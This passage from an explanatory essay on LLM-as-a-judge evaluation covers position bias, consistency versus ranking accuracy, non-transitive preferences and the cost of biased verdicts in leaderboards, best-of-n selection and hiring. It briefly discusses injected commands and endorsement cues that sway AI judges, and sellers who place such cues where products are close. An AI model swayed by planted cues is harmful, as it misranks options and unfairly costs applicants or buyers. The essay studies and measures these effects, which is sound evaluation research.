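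This shows which errors are surprising, but not which ones damage the ranking. When every text meets every other text equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking is just the order of total wins, and any reversed verdict moves one win from one text to another. Errors do more damage when they push a text's total in a consistent direction. Suppose ten texts have a clear order from first to tenth, and a judge compares all 45 pairs. If it gets all nine pairs of immediate neighbours wrong, the fifth text wrongly beats the fourth but wrongly loses to the sixth, so its total is unchanged. The only damage is that the first two texts tie, as do the last two. If the judge instead gets the ten most distant pairs wrong, which is only one more error, the top five texts all finish with five wins and the bottom five with four, so the ranking separates only the top half from the bottom half.

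Brocai and Becker found the same pattern in a simulation. They drew the strengths of the texts from a normal distribution and generated human verdicts with the Bradley-Terry model. They then created judges that agreed with exactly 60 per cent of the human verdicts and differed only in which verdicts they disagreed with. The more a judge's disagreements fell on pairs far apart in strength, the less its ranking resembled the true one. This also held when the simulated human always picked the better text. The judges differed less when overall agreement was higher, so the effect matters most for weak judges.

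Brocai and Becker also say that a judge that is reliable on distant pairs but breaks close ties by length is much better than one with the opposite pattern. The simulation doesn't test this, because its errors depended on the size of the gap, not on which text was longer. The errors on close pairs therefore didn't systematically favour any particular text.

They also ran an experiment with six small judges and two collections of 200 texts each. CLEAR contains school reading passages that teachers compared for ease of understanding, and ASAP 2.0 contains student essays that people scored from 1 to 6. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The "close" and "far" columns below show the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed, for the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest gaps in human scores. "Ranking" is the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and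 the human one.

| Judge | CLEAR: close | CLEAR: far | CLEAR: ranking | ASAP: close | ASAP: far | ASAP: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 | 74% | 85% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 | 62% | 84% | 0.674 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 | 65% | 94% | 0.726 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 | 77% | 94% | 0.690 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 | 19% | 53% | 0.668 |
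| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 | 78% | 95% | 0.735 |

The most striking case is Gemma 3 4B, which kept its verdict in only 22 per cent of all pairs on CLEAR, with every flip favouring the text shown first. Yet it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4 nano, which kept its verdict in 78 per cent.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.897 with consistency on far pairs, 0.245 with consistency on close pairs, and 0.559 with consistency on all pairs. Only the correlation for far pairs was statistically significant, but Brocai and Becker did not test whether the correlations differed from each other. The low figure for close pairs also depends on combining the two collections. Calculated from the table for each collection separately, it is about 0.03 for the reading passages and 0.83 for the essays. Neither figure is precise, because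 each is based on only six judges, but the essay results don't support the idea that consistency on close pairs is uninformative.

Brocai and Becker chose educational texts because they have human scores for each item, and small models because larger ones come close to the maximum on these texts. The results may not carry over to chatbot answers or to stronger judges. Brocai and Becker also accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and as evaluators try to rank leading models that perform almost equally well. An evaluator also needs human scores to know which pairs are far apart, and with those scores, comparing the judge's ranking with the human one is a more direct test.

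### Which errors average out?

Gemma 3 4B could rank texts despite its position bias because every pair appeared in both orders. With a margin of m and a position shift of b, the better text wins with an average probability of ½[s(m + b) + s(m − b)]. This is above one half whenever m is positive, however large b is. With m = 1 and b = 3, the better text wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent without position bias, so the evaluator needs more comparisons.

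Contradictory preferences also tend to average out. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking can satisfy. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such contradictions in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on groups of three systems. They found contradictions on 4.0 per cent of prompts when the systems were far apart and 8.5 per cent when all three were close. Position bias caused some of these, but others remained among verdicts that did not depend on the order of the answers. After averaging over prompts and both orders, Xu and colleagues found no such cycle among 20 systems.

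But the averages could still mislead. Many leaderboards compare every system with one fixed opponent. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 systems in turn as the opponent, only 20 per cent kept the same rank throughout. The ranking came closer to one based on human votes when they compared every pair of systems and fitted a Bradley-Terry model.

In Brocai and Becker's experiment, nearly all the apparent contradictions involved ties, where a judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. That is reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to detect, but the combined difference between A and C is large enough to notice.

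A preference for length or for one developer's style, by contrast, favours the same systems in every comparison, so neither reversing the order nor adding comparisons removes it. Soumik warns that the preference for Markdown could disadvantage models trained on text that contained less of it. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on how well they rank whole systems, because a test on individual answers that ignores their source can miss a bias for or against a particular system.

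*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* reports a comparison from November 2026 in which five judges assessed answers by nine systems to 4,000 prompts on which Chatbot Arena users had already voted. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most consistent verdicts when the order of the answers changed (89.4 per cent), but its ranking of the systems had a correlation of only 0.67 with the voters' ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent (83.0 per cent), but its ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the voters'. This fits Brocai and Becker's claim that consistency is a weak guide to ranking accuracy.

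GPT-6 Luna's ranking had a correlation of only 0.17 with the voters' ranking, and it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did. On 23 pairs of systems between which voters had a clear preference, Haiku reliably reached the voters' conclusion for 22 pairs with 25 verdicts each. Luna failed to do so for 16 pairs, even with the largest samples available (up to 100 verdicts). The voters aren't necessarily right, and Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, but more data would not remove its disagreement with them.

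Some systematic preferences may be too small to matter. In *Reliability without Validity*, the measured preference for longer answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, although they all used the same instructions. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that correcting for style and self-preference hardly changed their rankings. They had judges compare answers to questions from five benchmarks, then checked the rankings against the models' actual accuracy. The rank correlation was above 0.9 on four of the five, even though both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58 per cent of pairs.

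On those pairs, the judges relied partly on a surface feature that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model keeps repeating itself after its final answer. Adding echo to one answer lowered the chance that OpenAI's o3 would choose it from 65 to 29 per cent, while adding echo to the other answer raised the first answer's chance to 81 per cent. A bias against echo helps rank the models correctly because weaker models echo more, so a cue unrelated to accuracy would not help in this way.

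When only one answer was correct, echo changed the choice rate by 7 points instead of 52. Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness in these cases. But the same shift in log-odds would produce a 7-point change if o3 favoured the correct answer by about 3.6 log-odds, or 97 per cent accuracy, so this may be another ceiling effect. Remeli and Hardt also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which excludes the closest contests, and they did not test models trained to win comparisons.

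### What does a wrong choice cost?

Choosing the worse of two near-equal options is a common error but a cheap one. With a wide gap, the error is expensive but rare. If the loss from a wrong choice is proportional to the latent margin m, the expected loss is the margin multiplied by the probability of error:

expected loss = m × s(b − m)

where b is the bias shift towards the worse option. The table compares no cue with a shift of 1.3, which is about what the injected command caused in GPT-4o in the recruitment test.

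| Latent margin m | Error rate, no cue | Expected loss, no cue | Error rate, b = 1.3 | Expected loss, b = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 78.6% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.19 | 69.0% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 18.2% | 0.27 | 45.0% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.24 | 33.2% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.14 | 15.4% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 6.3% | 0.25 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives (m − 1)e^(m − b) = 1, and the loss at that point is m − 1. Without a cue, the expected loss peaks at 0.28, at a margin of about 1.28. With the cue, the peak rises to 0.68 and moves to a margin of about 1.68. The expected loss is therefore greatest when the model usually prefers the better option but not strongly enough to withstand the cue, rather than in the closest or clearest choices. GPT-4o's margin in the one-requirement recruitment test was about 1.73, so BiasRecBench happened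 to test the injected command close to the margin where it does the most damage.

The calculation assumes that the model's margin reflects how much is really at stake, but it doesn't when a judge overlooks something as serious as a wrong dose of medicine. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 ranked pairs of candidates by a measured property. Its accuracy was near chance when the values were similar and rose only to about 65 per cent for the widest gaps. That is a margin of 0.6, so a cue as strong as the chief executive's endorsement (0.7) could reverse the model's preference even for the widest gaps. The expected loss would then keep growing with the real gap, because the error rate hardly falls.

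### From leaderboards to hiring

Brocai and Becker's argument is strongest for rankings of many systems or texts that vary widely in quality. An evaluator who balances the order in which options are presented can tolerate many inconsistent judgments between closely ranked options, provided the errors don't favour one kind of answer.

An evaluator choosing between two nearly equal systems cannot rely on pairs that differ widely in quality. Random errors mean that the evaluator needs more prompts, often thousands, but a systematic shift toward the weaker system reverses the result if it is larger than the margin between the two. If a concise system leads by 0.2 in log-odds and the judge gives its wordier rival an advantage of 0.5, the concise system wins 43 per cent of comparisons instead of 55. A developer who then picks the wrong system loses a little quality on every answer. For the companies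 behind the systems, the order on a public leaderboard may matter much more than the size of the gap.

Best-of-n selection falls between these cases. Picking an answer of quality 0.69 barely matters if the best alternative is 0.70, but it does matter if the best is 0.90. Landesberg's recovery measure reflects this by weighting each error by the quality lost. Cues become more of a problem as the number of candidates grows. If one answer in ten carries a cue that the judge favours, the chance that at least one candidate carries it is 34 per cent with four candidates and 97 per cent with 32.

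Errors can't average out in a single hire. An employer who rejects the slightly better of two applicants loses little, but that applicant loses the whole job. The applicant's loss doesn't shrink as the gap narrows, so the number of decisions the cue changes measures harm better than the expected loss above. With b = 1.3, that number peaks at a margin of 0.65 (half the bias shift), where the cue lowers the better applicant's chance of being hired by 31 percentage points. If many employers use the same model, the same applicants may also be rejected repeatedly.

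*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) considers decisions with even higher stakes, such as which homeless households should get housing first. It suggests counting circular preferences before relying on a model's ranking. A high count is a good reason not to use the ranking, but a low count is weaker evidence for using it, because a judge that always preferred the longer case file would produce no circular preferences.

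The argument that errors average out fails most clearly when a seller can choose where to put the cues. A cue that shifts the log-odds by 1.3 raises the seller's sales by 31 percentage points against a rival whose product is better by 0.65, but by only 4.5 points against one that is better by 4. Sellers therefore have the most reason to use cues where products are close. Suppose a third of a shop's choices have a margin of 0.5, a third 2 and a third 4. Spreading the cue evenly adds 19 errors per 100 choices that carry it, while using it only on the closest choices adds 31. Each buyer loses little, but the seller benefits as much as if the product's quality had risen by 1.3, probably at much lower cost, and so has less incentive to improve the product.

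### What should evaluators report?

Because an overall rate depends on the mix of easy and close choices, evaluators should first report results separately for each range of quality gaps, with and without the cue. Brocai and Becker also recommend measures that take the gap into account, but don't choose one, because the right measure depends on how people supplied the reference judgments. Landesberg advises stating what decision the judge will make and testing the judge on candidates as similar to each other as those it will compare in use. For best-of-n selection, this means reporting tie rates and recovery as well as correlation.

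Evaluators should also report the distribution of gaps in actual use, which may differ greatly from the distribution in the benchmark. They can estimate the distribution in actual use by running the model without cues on a sample of real choices, several times and in both orders. They can then combine this distribution with the bias shift to predict how much harm a cue will do. The table applies the same shift of 1.3 to two sets of choices, with the cue always on the weaker option.

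| | 90% at margin 4, 10% at margin 1 | 10% at margin 4, 90% at margin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors per 100 choices | 7.1 | 27.9 |
| Extra expected loss per choice | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The same bias causes about four times as many extra errors in the second set but only about 1.5 times as much extra loss. In the first set, the easy choices account for more than half of the extra errors and 84 per cent of the extra loss because there are so many of them. An evaluator who tested only close choices would miss most of that harm, while one who tested only easy choices would need a very large sample to detect the bias.

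A report of the bias shift should include a margin of error and a separate estimate for each range of quality gaps. It should also state which options carried the cue, because a rate measured with randomly placed cues will be too low for a market in which sellers add cues wherever the competition is close.
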